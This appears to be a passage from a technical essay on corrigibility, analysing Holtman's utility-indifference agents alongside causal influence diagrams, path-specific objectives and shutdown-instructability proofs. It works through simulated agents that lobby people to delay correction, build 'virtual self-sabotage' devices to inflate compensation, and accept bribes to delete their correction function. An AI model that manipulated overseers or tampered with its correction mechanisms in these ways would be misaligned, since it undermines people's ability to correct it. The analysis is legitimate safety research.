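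Holtman would add a safety zone around the core and the receiver, with a penalty for any object that enters it. His later paper describes a version for the core with five metres of mostly empty space and sensors that detect intruders. The penalty has to be larger than what the agent could gain by reaching the core, which might be an enormous amount if it could feed in false production figures. Holtman therefore first limits the reward for cars to twice the production he expects. If he expects production worth 20 points a step and the discount factor is 0.9, the limit would be 40 points a step, worth at most $40/(1-0.9) = 400$ points in total. A penalty slightly above 400 would then be enough.

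If the penalty were set far higher as a precaution, a capable agent might divert all its resources from car production to protecting its core from natural disasters and possible attackers. It might also endanger people who never meant to attack it.

Soares and colleagues' objection to penalties applies here too, because the agent may find a way in that the definition of the safety zone doesn't cover. The objection is weaker for an agent that gains nothing from a press or a broken button in itself, since the penalty only has to exceed incidental gains. But those gains can be large. In the factory with the arm, a gamble with a 0.7 chance of winning is worth 8 points more than ordinary production. If using the arm is part of the gamble, the penalty for using it has to exceed 8 points to deter the agent. An attacker could also create a situation in which the agent gains from interfering, a possibility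 that Holtman mentions but doesn't explore.

His claim that the agent meets all five requirements therefore depends partly on engineering. He proves that the agent follows the right reward function before and after a press. For the second and third requirements, he relies on the button's physical design and assumes that the agent's normal goal gives it no separate reason to interfere with the button.

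Deterring the agent also requires a much larger loss when it does gain from influencing the update. In the ten-step factory with an attack, the agent gains 10 points by lobbying and loses one car, worth 2 points. The designers would have to make it lose more than five cars for each lobbying action, and do this for every way of influencing people that it might discover.

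## Interfering with the compensation itself

In the cases so far, the agent acts on the people, their button or their terminal, but does not change the formula for its compensation. In his earlier paper, Holtman also describes two cases in which the agent interferes with the compensation. In one, it builds a device that inflates the compensation. In the other, an outsider pays it to delete the formula.

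These cases can arise because the earlier paper treats the agent's reward function as part of the world, stored in its computing core. A sensor might read the function there, and an action might change it. The core holds the same full function $R$ before and after the button press. $R$ contains $R_N$ for the normal goal, $R_S$ for the goal after the press, and a correction function, the earlier form of the balancing term:

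$$f_c(rx) = V(R_N, R_N x) - V(R_S, R_S x)$$

The first entry in each term is the reward function used for scoring. The second is the state of the world, made up of the function in the core and everything else, $x$. The real agent therefore calculates its compensation by imagining two other agents, one whose core holds only $R_N$ and one whose core holds only $R_S$.

### Virtual self-sabotage

To prove that this formula works, Holtman had to make an assumption closely related to condition C2, that the rest of the world behaves the same way whichever function the core holds. He therefore asked whether an agent could make this assumption false.

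The agent can interfere with the compensation by building a device with a sensor that reads the core and a mechanism that stops electric car production if the core holds $R_S$ alone. The device never activates in reality, because the real core holds $R$ even after the press. It activates only in the calculation of the second term. Holtman calls this virtual self-sabotage.

The ten-step factory without an attack shows what the agent gains. People press the button after step 3. The agent can build the device in step 1, but then it produces no cars in that step.

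| | Real petrol cars | Real electric cars | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No device | 60 | 70 | 140 | 70 | 200 |
| Device | 40 | 70 | 140 | 0 | 250 |
| Device, and lobbying for an earlier press | 18 | 80 | 160 | 0 | 258 |

The first term is what an imagined agent with $R_N$ in its core could earn by building petrol cars for the seven steps after the press. The device doesn't affect this term, because the agent's core holds $R_N$. The second term should be the 70 points that the real agent will earn from electric cars, so that subtracting it cancels those earnings. But with the device in place, the imagined agent with $R_S$ in its core can't build electric cars and earns nothing, so nothing is subtracted and the real agent keeps its 70 points.

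This also gives the agent a reason to make the press happen sooner. A step after the press is now worth 30 points, compared with 20 before it, because the agent earns 10 points from real electric cars and 20 in compensation for petrol cars. In the last row, the agent gives up one car in step 2 to bring the press forward by one step, and gains 8 points overall.

Holtman simulated this at five levels of lobbying power from 0.6 to 1.5, with the device available only in step three. The agent built the device at every level and lobbied for an earlier press. At a power of 0.6, the press came after step five instead of step six, and at powers from 0.7 to 1 it came after step four. At 1.5, it came after step three, when the agent had just finished the device. An earlier press would have made the device useless, because the agent receives the compensation only once, at the press.

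### Hiding the core

After the press, an agent with $R$ in its core and an agent with $R_S$ in its core take the same actions. The device therefore can't tell them apart by watching the factory and has to measure something inside the core. Holtman's first remedy is to make this measurement impossible in practice by shielding the core and placing noise generators outside it, which produce electromagnetic noise, sound and even gravitational noise. A penalty keeps objects out of a safety zone around this equipment. A sensor outside the zone could then add at most a tiny amount to the compensation, less than the resources it would use up.

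This works for an agent that knows physics perfectly. A weaker agent calculates both terms with its own model of the world, which may be mistaken. If the model predicts that some sensor could read the core through the noise, the second term falls and the compensation rises, even though the sensor would never work. Holtman points out that only the agent's belief matters here.

The agent also wouldn't discover its mistake by watching the device, because a working device and a useless one both do nothing as long as the core holds $R$. An agent that acts on a false belief usually gets less than it expected and can learn from the shortfall. This agent gets everything it expected, because the same mistaken model calculates the compensation.

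### A redesigned correction function

Holtman finds shielding unsatisfying, because the sabotage happens only in an imagined world. He prefers to change that world so that no sensor in it could tell the agents apart. His redesigned correction function is

$$f_{cT}(rx) = V^{TN}(R_N, rx) - V^{TS}(R_S, rx).$$

Both imagined agents now start with the same core as the real one, so each core holds $R$. The superscripts stand for two rules for how an agent uses the contents of its core. Under $TN$, an agent that finds $R$ there acts on $R_N$, and under $TS$ it acts on $R_S$. These rules lie outside the modelled world, so no device can affect them.

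In the ten-step factory, the device that looks for $R_S$ would now find $R$ in every case and never go off. The second term would stay at 70 points, and the agent would have wasted a step of production, for a total of 180 points instead of 200. The agent could instead set the device to react to $R$. But then the device would stop electric production in reality too, so the agent would lose 70 points and subtract 70 fewer, again for a total of 180.

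The redesign should also deal with sensors that work only in the agent's imagination, since even an imaginary sensor would get the same reading from each core. The learning agent described earlier has a similar protection, because its model can't use the input signal to predict the rest of the world.

The new formula makes the safety claim harder to interpret. The original proof compares the agent after the press with an ordinary agent that has $R_S$ in its core. The new proof compares the agent with one that has $R$ in its core and treats it as $R_S$. But the new proof needs only one condition instead of three, which is that the real agent and the two imagined ones always choose actions that leave the function in the core unchanged. Holtman compares this to reducing the attack surface of a computer system.

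### Paying the agent to delete the formula

The remaining condition fails if somebody makes it worthwhile for the agent to change its own reward function. Normally the agent has a reason not to, because it judges the future by its current function. Holtman tested this by letting the agent change its reward for each electric car built before the press, originally 1 point, without losing any production. The agent was indifferent to new values of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, since it would still build petrol cars at 2 points each. It refused values of 2 and above, which could have led it to build electric cars instead.

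The agent therefore protects its correction function only because it would lose points otherwise, and an outsider can offer it more points than it would lose. In Holtman's simulation, the Bribal Cat appears just before step three and offers the agent extra petrol cars if it replaces its correction function with zero. At a lobbying power of 0.6, the agent refuses offers of 0, 2 and 4 cars but accepts 6. It then behaves like the baseline agent and lobbies for seven steps, which delays the press from after step six to after step eleven.

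The agent accepts a low offer because it doesn't care when people press the button. The five-step delay does no harm by its current function, and it loses only the seven cars that it will later give up for lobbying. Discounted to the time of the offer, those cars are worth about 9.4 points, or about 4.7 petrol cars. The Cat raises its offer two cars at a time, so 6 is the first offer above that value.

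The agent can foresee the bribe, and at some levels of lobbying power it prepares for the offer. When the offer was 6 cars and the power was 1.5 or 3, the agent first lobbied for an earlier press, which then came right after it accepted the bribe, so its altered self had no time to waste cars on lobbying. At powers of 2 and 4, it moved the press to just before the offer and never took the bribe. It probably didn't need to take it, because the first term of the correction function would already include the cars it could have accepted in the virtual future.

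Holtman finds it encouraging that an agent about to lose its function tries to make sure its successor still serves that function well. But he leaves open whether a clever attacker could use this tendency against people.

### The trouble with a larger penalty

To make bribery harder, Holtman adds a penalty of 10,000 points for any change to the reward function. The agent now refuses a bribe of 5,004 cars but accepts one of 5,006. Since a petrol car is worth 2 points, the penalty raises the bribe needed by 5,000 cars, and a briber who can supply the extra cars still succeeds.

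A larger penalty would deter interference more strongly, but it would also make the agent easier to threaten. Holtman imagines an attacker who will change the agent's function unless the agent hands over 2 cars, and warns that the agent will comply even if the threat isn't very credible. Suppose the attacker threatens to delete the correction function in the factory above. Without the penalty, the agent would lose about 9.4 points from the deletion. Two cars are worth 4 points, so the agent hands them over only if this lowers the chance of deletion by more than about 43 percentage points. With the penalty, the agent would lose about 10,009 points, so it would hand over the cars to lower the chance by as little as 0.04 percentage points.

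Like an oversized penalty for the safety zone, this one would also make the agent spend heavily on guarding against unlikely accidents.

A smaller penalty might work if the designers also limited the reward for cars, as Holtman proposes for his safety zone. If extra cars could add at most 20 points a step, a penalty slightly above 200 points would make the agent refuse every bribe of this kind. The attacker who demanded 2 cars would need a more credible threat, but about a 2 percent chance of it being carried out would still be enough.

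Some attacks leave the agent no choice. In another of Holtman's examples, an unstoppable weasel gets into the core and chews through the wiring, and no agent could remain corrigible in that world. He concludes that a proof of corrigibility always has to limit what the world may contain. It is unclear what could still be proved about an agent that may lose its reward function, though he mentions that one might show it acts correctly until then. He also suggests rewarding the agent for raising an alarm when it expects the loss. He thinks an agent under attack would probably call for help anyway, but an agent that wants the bribe has no such reason to warn anyone.

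### Why these repairs don't stop the lobbying

Every condition of the proof holds when the agent lobbies in the second car factory. Nothing reads the core, and nobody rewards the agent for changing its container reward function. A penalty for changing the function has no effect on lobbying, because lobbying doesn't change the function.

In that factory, the device raises the compensation by lowering its second term, while the people's attack reduces the compensation by lowering its first term.

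Holtman considered a device that would lower the first term. The device could recognise an agent that ignores the button press from its behaviour, since it would still be building petrol cars, so shielding the core wouldn't help. He dismissed the idea because such a device could only reduce the agent's compensation, so the agent would have no reason to build one. But in the second car factory, the people have the same effect without the agent building anything.

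The redesigned correction function doesn't change this. It gives the imagined agents the same core as the real one, but the agent in the first term still has to behave differently after the press, because the term measures what the real agent could have earned by ignoring the people. So the agent's totals stay the same in the ten-step factory with the attack, and it still lobbies.

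## What causal diagrams say about the incentive

According to S2, the balanced agent is indifferent to the input signal, yet in the second car factory it gives up cars to delay the people who send that signal. A causal influence diagram can show how both are possible, because it traces every way an action can affect the agent's reward.

### Nodes, arrows and control incentives

A causal influence diagram consists of nodes joined by arrows. Decision nodes stand for the agent's choices, utility nodes for its rewards, and chance nodes for everything else. An arrow means that the node at its tail directly influences the node at its head. If the arrow leads into a decision node, the agent knows the value at the tail when it decides.

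*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an algorithm that chooses posts for a user and earns a reward for clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence the clicks. If emotional users click more predictably, the algorithm can earn more reward by showing posts that stir strong emotions.

To test whether an agent has a reason to influence some variable $X$, we can imagine separating the action's effect on $X$ from all its other effects. Let $\mathcal{U}$ be the agent's total utility, $d$ some alternative decision, and $X_d$ the value $X$ would have had after that decision. $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ is then the total the agent would get if $X$ took the value $X_d$ while everything else followed from what the agent actually did. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on $X$, or control incentive for short, if for every optimal policy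 $\pi^*$ some decision $d$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}\left[\,\mathcal{U}_{X_d} - \mathcal{U} \;\middle|\; o\,\right] \neq 0,$$

where $o$ is what the agent knows when it decides.

The definition of a control incentive leaves out things the agent would like but can't bring about. As Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, a chess program would always gain if its opponent resigned at once. But if none of its moves can make the opponent resign, it has no control incentive on the resignation.

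Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision admits a control incentive on $X$ exactly when a directed path leads from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. If there is no such path, the agent has no control incentive on $X$, whatever the numbers are. If there is a path, some choice of numbers would create the incentive, but the actual numbers may not.

In the posts example, the path runs from the posts through the user's opinions to the clicks. Everitt and colleagues propose removing this path by rewarding the algorithm for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. Changing the user's opinions then doesn't affect the reward.

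### The second factory as a diagram

The ten-step factory with an attack fits this framework well, because the agent can lobby only in step 1. We can fix the agent's best policy for the later steps in advance. The decision to lobby then affects the agent's total by three routes.

- Lobbying reduces the number of cars built in step 1, which lowers the total.
- Lobbying delays the people's visit to the terminal, which delays the new signal. The signal determines which payload scores the agent and when the balancing term arrives.
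- Lobbying delays the people's visit, which delays the attack they would make on a factory that ignored them. The date of that attack determines the size of the balancing term.

The visit and the signal both lie on a path from the decision to the total, so the diagram allows a control incentive on either. We need the numerical values to tell which of these incentives the agent has.

The balanced agent's best plan is to lobby, which earns it 168 points in total. Suppose it lobbies, but a device in the terminal sends the electric payload after step 3, as if the agent hadn't lobbied. The people still visit the terminal after step 4. The agent earns 58 points from petrol cars and 70 from electric ones. In the virtual future, the attack comes after step 7, so the old payload would earn four steps of petrol production and three of electric production, or 110 points. The total is $58 + 70 + 110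 - 70 = 168$, the same as without the device.

Suppose the agent lobbies but the people still visit the terminal after step 3. The attack in the virtual future comes after step 6, the old payload would earn only 100 points, and the total falls to $58 + 70 + 100 - 70 = 158$. The agent therefore has a control incentive on the people's act of updating, but not on the signal. The table gives the same calculation for three other cases from the ten-step factory.

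| Agent and factory | Best total | Total if only the signal followed the other decision | Total if the people's visit followed the other decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced agent, attack three steps after the update | 168 | 168 | 158 |
| Balanced agent, no attack | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Balanced agent, attack after step 6 whatever the date of the update | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Baseline agent | 138 | 128 | 128 |

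The baseline agent has a control incentive on both. The balanced agent has one on the visit only if the visit sets the date of the attack.

A control incentive doesn't always lead to lobbying. If a lobbying action used up six cars instead of one, the balanced agent would leave the people alone and earn 160 points. But if the people happened to come a step later, the agent would earn 170, so it would still have a control incentive. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams can't compare the strength of incentives.

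### Why Holtman's diagram fits both agents

Holtman drew a causal influence diagram of the balanced agent in 2020. Each of its three time steps has a chance node for the input terminal's signals, another for the rest of the world, and nodes for the agent's action and reward. The diagram represents condition C2 by having no arrow from the signals to the rest of the world in the next step.

Holtman admits that this diagram fits the baseline agent equally well. The reward depends on the signal for both agents, so both diagrams need an arrow from the signal to the reward. The balancing term works by making two amounts cancel, and arrows don't show amounts. He wrote that work was ongoing to find a diagram that would show what is special about the balanced agent.

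S1 suggests one. Until the update arrives, the balanced agent imitates an agent with a permanent petrol payload, so we can draw that agent instead. The signal doesn't affect that agent's reward, so the arrow between them disappears. The graphical criterion then rules out a control incentive on the signal without any arithmetic.

In the first factory, the people's visit affects only the signal. Once the signal no longer leads to the reward, neither does the visit, so the agent has no reason to delay it. In the second factory, a path still runs from lobbying, through the visit and the attack, to petrol production and the reward.

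### Counterfactual planning

Holtman later developed counterfactual planning, a design method that makes such changes to the diagram directly. The designer draws two diagrams. The learning diagram describes the world where the agent actually runs, including the people, the terminal and the records it learns from. The planning diagram describes an imaginary world. The agent works out the best policy for the imaginary world and then carries out the resulting actions in the real one.

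If the planning diagram copies the real world, the agent has the same problem as the baseline agent, and its best plan is to go to the terminal and enter a payload that returns an enormous reward. In Holtman's example, the original payload deducts points for every person the agent harms, and 500 people guard the terminal. The agent would harm all 500 because the reward far outweighs the deductions.

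In the safer design, Holtman reroutes the arrows in the planning diagram so that the current payload scores every future step. No path then leads from the terminal's future signals to the reward, so the agent gains nothing by fighting past the guards to enter a new payload.

Holtman says that this agent behaves exactly like the balanced agent. He prefers the new construction because the diagram shows that the path is missing, whereas the balancing term requires a long proof.

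The agent also lobbies. Holtman notes that it might develop indirect incentives to block use of the terminal, and refers to the simulations of the second factory. The planning diagram represents people and the rest of the environment with a single node. The designer can't cut the path from the agent's actions through that node to its reward, because the agent also needs that path to earn points for building cars.

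### A means or a side effect?

Online, Holtman has described the lobbying as a side effect of the agent managing events that are correlated with the update. This matters for the diagnosis because Everitt and colleagues' definition of a control incentive excludes side effects. If changing a variable doesn't help the agent earn its reward, the agent has no control incentive on that variable, even if every optimal policy changes it in the same way.

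In the second factory, the agent delays the attack by delaying the people's visit, so the visit's delay is not a side effect. If the visit's timing stayed the same, lobbying would lower the agent's total from 160 points to 158.

Holtman's description would fit a slightly different factory, in which lobbying makes the people slower at everything. They visit the terminal one step later and, separately, move the date of any attack from step 6 to step 7. The agent still earns 160 points without lobbying and 168 with it, but it would also earn 168 if it lobbied and the people came to the terminal on the original date. It therefore lobbies only to delay the attack. The later visit is a by-product, though the people get their update a step late whether or not the agent intended that.

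His description also fits the input signal in his own factory. When the agent delays the visit, the new signal arrives later too, but the agent gains nothing from the later arrival.

Carey and colleagues warned about this kind of problem in 2020. They write that the absence of an incentive on one variable is useful in practice only if no other variable acts as a proxy for it, because an incentive on the proxy can lead to the same decisions. In the second factory, the signal normally changes when the people visit the terminal, so the agent's incentive to delay the visit has the same effect as an incentive to delay the signal.

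### Influence without an incentive

An agent can also influence people systematically without having a control incentive on anything they think or do. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) attributes a version of this point to Armstrong and Gorman (2021). If part of the world carries information about the agent's utility, the agent may influence that part systematically even though doing so doesn't help it.

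Farquhar and colleagues call part of the world manipulable if deliberate actions can easily do harm through it, and unstable if actions with no such aim can easily do so too. They compare something manipulable but stable to a puzzle box, which comes apart if you press the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. Removing an agent's control incentive protects against manipulation, but this is safe only if the part of the world involved is also stable.

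Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate the difference in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users become more interested in the topics the system shows them, and those who get good recommendations become more likely to return. An ordinary system gradually encourages predictable users to use the platform and develop even more predictable tastes. When the researchers removed the incentive to change users' preferences, the preferences still drifted, but more slowly, and the recommendations stayed about as accurate. Even a system that chose articles at random caused some drift, and accurate recommendations made it faster because they showed users the same topics more often.

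In Holtman's factory, the people's decision is manipulable but stable. They change the date of their visit only if the agent spends resources on lobbying, so removing the agent's reason to lobby would be enough to prevent the manipulation. In real life, if the factory built very good petrol cars, buyers might grow fond of them and put off the update, even if the agent gained nothing from the delay.

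### Path-specific objectives

The simulated recommendation system lost its incentive because Farquhar and colleagues gave it a path-specific objective, which counts the effects of an action only along chosen paths in the diagram. They divide the state of the world into a delicate part $Z$, which the agent shouldn't use as a means to its ends, and a robust part, which it may influence freely. The agent compares its options using

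$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\, Z_{\bar a},\, a}.$$

This is the total utility if the agent takes action $a$ now and follows policy $\pi$ later, while the delicate part develops as it would have after some default action $\bar a$. The agent can't improve this score by changing $Z$, because the change doesn't enter the calculation.

In the simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10. A person is standing on the short way, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. If the person's position is the delicate part and the agent's calculation assumes the person stays on the path, the short way is worth nothing, so the agent takes the long way.

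This agent still responds to what has actually happened. Farquhar and colleagues also tested a version that acts at random a tenth of the time and so sometimes pushes the person in by accident. After such a push, the agent takes the short way because the person is no longer on it. Its average reward is 1.43 points.

Such an objective would stop the lobbying in the ten-step factory. If the delicate part is the date of the people's visit, and the default action is building ten petrol cars without lobbying, the agent judges lobbying as if the people came after step 3 in any case. The balanced agent then counts 158 points for lobbying and 160 for not lobbying, so it doesn't lobby. The baseline agent counts 128 and 130, so it doesn't lobby either. An agent with this objective therefore wouldn't need a balancing term to leave the visit alone.

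But the designers would have to choose correctly which parts of the environment to treat as delicate. If they chose only the input signal, the balanced agent would still lobby, because it would get 168 points by lobbying and 160 otherwise. In the factory where lobbying delays the visit and the attack separately, treating only the visit as delicate wouldn't help either.

The agent might also influence another decision. Suppose that by giving up one car in step 1, it could persuade the people to wait four steps after a failed update instead of three. The people would still visit the terminal on the original date, but the virtual future would contain one more step of petrol production, and the agent's total would rise from 160 points to 168. The designers would therefore have to protect every decision the people might make about the factory from the agent's influence, including what they would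 do in situations that never arise.

The agent also needs an estimate of what the people would have done after the default action. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to get one.

- The designers can simulate the world under a trustworthy default policy. This is the most principled option, but it requires a good model of the people.
- They can write down a rule for how the delicate part usually develops.
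- They can freeze the delicate part in its present state, which works if it would have changed little anyway.

Experiments can determine the right estimate only for effects that take one time step. This isn't a problem in Holtman's simulated factory, because the simulator contains the people's decision rule. Outside a simulation, the designers would have to rely on assumptions. They would also have to observe at least part of the delicate state, which is difficult when it consists of people's beliefs.

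In step 1 of the ten-step factory, nobody has visited the terminal yet, so freezing would make the agent plan as if nobody ever will. It would expect 200 points without lobbying and 198 with it, so it wouldn't lobby. But it would also leave the people's reaction out of every other plan, which would add to its bureaucratic blindness.

Farquhar and colleagues add that deciding which parts of the world count as delicate is ethically complicated. A factory may have good reasons to influence its customers, for example to warn them that a car has a defect. An objective that ignored every effect on people's decisions would give the factory no incentive to warn them.

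### What utility indifference guarantees

Carey and Everitt use causal influence diagrams to examine what compensating an agent achieves for the people who change its goals. In their model, the agent acts, a person requests shutdown or doesn't, and the agent acts again. They call a policy shutdown instructable if it has three properties.

- It is obedient, which means that the agent shuts down whenever the person requests it.
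- It keeps the person vigilant, so that they request shutdown whenever, given what they know, letting the agent continue would be worse.
- It is cautious, which means that the person can expect no harm from shutting the agent down. This stops the agent from avoiding shutdown by making itself indispensable.

Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown instructable policy never leaves the person with a negative expected utility. They also prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to a kind of control. Under this control, letting the agent run would still be at least as good for the person as shutting it down after any change in their values or behaviour that kept them vigilant.

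These properties depend on what happens, not on the agent's reasons. A person who fails to request shutdown in time isn't vigilant, whether the agent delayed the request on purpose or by accident.

Carey and Everitt analyse the compensation formula from 2015, which conditions on whether a request occurs. They prove that, under four conditions, it yields a weaker form of shutdown instructability, in which the agent obeys the requests that actually occur.

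1. Every plan that maximises the agent's normal reward, given that no request comes, keeps the person vigilant.
2. After the first part of any such plan, the agent is still able to obey.
3. Whatever the agent does, there is some chance of a request and some chance of none.
4. Whatever the agent does, shutting it down does the person no harm.

Most of the difficulty is in the first condition. It assumes that an agent that plans for the case where no one makes a request will leave the person's judgement intact. The designers hoped the compensation would ensure this. Holtman's agents also fail the third condition because they know exactly when the people will act.

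Whether the second factory violates the first condition depends on what counts as a request. If the request is the signal, the agent plans for a world where people visit the terminal but nothing reaches the core. The attack follows this failed update, so the agent's best plan includes lobbying. If the request is the people's act, the agent plans for a world where nobody visits the terminal. No update fails and no attack follows, so lobbying would gain the agent nothing and leave it with one car fewer.

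The same distinction applies to causal indifference, a method that Carey and Everitt credit to Jessica Taylor. Like the repair suggested for the coin example, it relies on an intervention. The agent looks for a policy that does well in two imagined cases, one in which something outside the model prevents the request and one in which it forces the request:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}^\pi[R^N \mid \text{do}(\text{no request})] + \mathbb{E}^\pi[R^S \mid \text{do}(\text{request})].$$

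$R^N$ is the normal reward and $R^S$ is the reward for shutting down. Because the agent also plans for the case where it is asked to shut down, it has a reason to stay able to do so and to avoid building sub-agents that wouldn't. Carey and Everitt prove that this method can achieve full shutdown instructability and that it only requires one obedient policy to exist. But they still have to assume that the resulting policy keeps the person vigilant.

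They also construct an example in which both methods fail. Half the time, a person wants the agent to shut down, and their request matches what they want unless the agent manipulates them. Manipulation earns the agent a little normal reward. The agent manipulates the person and then obeys whatever request it receives, but sometimes a manipulated person who wants a shutdown doesn't ask for one. The person's expected utility is −1/4, compared with 0 if the agent had simply shut down.

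This agent manipulates the person for a different reason than the balanced agent in the second factory, which would stop lobbying if lobbying no longer delayed the people's visit. This agent would manipulate the person even if doing so had no effect on their request, because it earns the extra reward either way.

Carey and Everitt propose making obedience, vigilance and caution constraints that the agent must satisfy while it maximises its reward. If at least one policy satisfies all three, the agent's policy will be shutdown instructable by definition. But vigilance and caution depend on what is really good for the person, so applying the constraints directly requires knowing the person's true utility function. As they acknowledge, designers who knew that function could instead build an agent that maximises it.

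## Proposals for removing the incentive

Path-specific objectives would stop the lobbying in the ten-step factory if the designers protect the right decisions. Most other proposals come from people who weren't thinking of Holtman's second factory. We can compare them by asking what the agent computes about a world in which people try to correct it and nothing seems to happen.

We did the factory calculations ourselves unless we name a source. They use the rules of the original ten-step example. People make their update after step 3, the agent can give up one car in step 1 to delay the update by one step, and people attack the petrol line three steps after an update that seems to have failed.

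### Changing the compensation

The incentive comes from $V^*_{[p]}$, the value of the old payload in the virtual future. Designers could try to change how the agent calculates that value or how much of the compensation it receives.

| What the agent receives at the update | Total without lobbying | Total with lobbying | Does it lobby? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full balancing term | 160 | 168 | yes |
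| The same, but people in the virtual future never react | 200 | 198 | no |
| The same, but the agent in the virtual future obeys | 130 | 138 | yes |
| 90 percent of the balancing term | 157 | 165 | yes |
| Armstrong and O'Rourke's variant, with $\epsilon = 0.1$ | 167 | 174 | yes |

Deleting the people's reaction from the virtual future works here, but the designers have to specify which actions count as a reaction. Suppose people plan no update but will close the petrol line after step 6 for unrelated reasons. The agent then expects 160 points. If its calculation leaves out the closure as well as the attack, an update after step 3 would bring its total to 200, so it would give up a car to talk people into an update they never wanted. Designers can always delete more, including in *counterfactual planning*, where they edit the agent's imagined world directly. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI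 Systems* (2021) points out that removing every reward from that world reliably creates indifference but also leaves the agent with no reason to do anything useful.

If the agent in the virtual future obeys the update, no correction fails and nobody attacks. But the old and new payloads both give 10 points for a step of electric production, so the balancing term is zero. The result is the baseline agent, which lobbies because the update does leave it worse off.

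A formula explains why the agent chose the stoppable petrol line when Holtman paid it 90 percent of the compensation. If the agent receives a share $k$ of the balancing term, it values everything after an update at

$$k\,V^*_{[p]} + (1-k)\,V^*_{[i]}.$$

With full compensation, only the old payload counts, but at 90 percent, a tenth of the new payload's value counts too. A production line that can't be stopped keeps building ten petrol cars a step, which the new payload scores at −20, so the agent expects to lose 2 points per step. The update also leaves the agent slightly worse off, so it lobbies, delaying the button press from after step six to after step eight.

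In the ten-step factory with an attack, neither reducing the compensation nor overcompensating the agent changes its incentive to lobby. The balancing term is 30 points whether or not the agent lobbies, so the gain from lobbying stays at 8 points for every value of $k$.

Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a different adjustment. They point out that an agent could delete its correction term without expecting to gain or lose anything, which makes the term unstable. They therefore consider subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new reward function. In Holtman's notation, the compensation becomes

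$$V^*_{[p]} - (1-\epsilon)\,V^*_{[i]}.$$

The agent now keeps a share $\epsilon$ of what it earns after the update, which gives it a small reason to welcome the change. In the ten-step factory, this reason outweighs the gain from delay only if $\epsilon$ is above 0.8. Above 1.2, the agent would give up a car to bring the update forward. But if people wouldn't attack, it would give up a car at any $\epsilon$ above 0.2. No single value is safe in both cases, so the designers would have to know in advance how people will treat a factory that ignores them. This is close to the hand-tuning that Armstrong's method was supposed to avoid.

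Armstrong and O'Rourke's own proof fixes the date of the change in advance, so it doesn't address lobbying over that date.

### Making the reward depend on a different event

Instead of compensating the agent, the other indifference methods in Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper change the event on which its reward depends. The paper's example is a robot at a concert where only adults may drink. At the entrance, the robot hands out wristbands. It loses a point for asking for ID, or if a human, who checks one visitor in a hundred, catches a mistake. Later it works at the bar, where it earns a point for serving someone with a wristband and loses one for serving someone without. The robot gives everybody a wristband, including teenagers, because this earns it 0.99 points per visitor, while judging visitors by their looks would earn it about half a point.

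One remedy, the policy counterfactual, makes the points at the bar depend on whether the visitor *would have had* a wristband if the robot had always asked for ID. Handing out extra wristbands doesn't change this, so the robot has no reason to do it.

In the factory, the payload would change on the date people would have made their update if the agent had never lobbied. The agent then expects 130 points without lobbying and 128 with it, so it leaves the people alone. It switches to electric cars after step 3 even if nobody is at the terminal, so people never see a correction fail. But Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that this method is not useful if people are to have actual control over the agent. If people make up their minds a step earlier than the agent's model predicts, the factory keeps building petrol cars until the predicted date.

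The causal counterfactual is meant to preserve actual control. It counts the agent's reward only in cases where chance, rather than the agent, determines the event. For the robot, these are the visitors whom a human checks. For the factory, suppose that a random device occasionally takes over the connection to the core, and that reward counts only when it does. Half of those times, the device delivers the electric payload after step 3, and the other half, it permanently blocks every update.

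If the device delivers the payload, lobbying lowers the total from 130 points to 128. If the device blocks it, people type at the terminal in vain and then attack, so lobbying raises the total from 160 to 168. On average, the agent expects 145 points without lobbying and 148 with it, so it lobbies. Armstrong and O'Rourke require the reward to be statistically independent of the chance event, and people's reactions to a blocked terminal seem to break that condition.

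A third method, effective disbelief, gives an agent a constant reward whenever some event happens, so the agent acts as if the event could never happen. If the event is a working update, the agent plans only for the case where the update fails, so it lobbies. If the event is the attack, the agent has no reason to lobby. But the method is valid only for events whose probability the agent can't influence, and this agent can prevent the attack by obeying.

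### Penalising manipulation

Instead of removing the agent's gain, designers could punish the lobbying. Holtman objected that no sensor could detect every kind of manipulation.

The penalty doesn't seem to need a very good sensor. Lobbying in the ten-step factory earns the agent a net 8 points, so a 100-point penalty would deter it if the sensor caught more than 8 percent of attempts.

However, the agent can choose how it manipulates people. One step of delay is worth 10 points, before subtracting the value of any cars the agent gives up. Suppose it could brief people selectively, in a way no sensor recognises, by giving up four cars instead of one. It would still gain 2 points. The penalty would then have led the agent to give up more cars for a kind of manipulation that people are less likely to notice. With a broader definition of manipulation, the penalty might cover selective briefings,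 but it would probably also penalise honest answers to people's questions.

The penalty does not change the agent's calculation about the failed correction. The agent still expects to lose its petrol line in the virtual future, and it still gains if people come later.

### Uncertainty about the goal

An agent might have no such motive if it regarded the correction as useful information. This is the idea of the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017. The agent's reward is a person's own utility, but the agent doesn't know exactly what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. If $U$ is what the action is worth to the person, the three options are worth

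$$\mathbb{E}[U], \qquad 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)].$$

A person who knows $U$ allows the action only when it is good for them, so waiting is at least as good for the agent as either alternative. The agent therefore has a reason to keep the off-switch working.

Suppose the agent in the factory thinks there is a 90 percent chance that people value a petrol car at 2 points and a 10 percent chance that they value it at −2. They will find out which is true after step 3 and tell the agent. Until then, it expects 16 points from a step of petrol production and 10 from a step of electric production, so it builds petrol cars. Lobbying would lower its expected total from 181 points to about 176, because the delay would leave the agent to decide without the people's advice for one more step.

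If a correction fails, the factory builds cars that people don't want, which is bad by this agent's own standard whether or not anyone attacks. The agent would even give up a car to get the people's verdict one step sooner, because that would raise its total to about 182. It therefore still has an incentive to influence them, and whether that incentive is harmless depends on how well they decide in a hurry.

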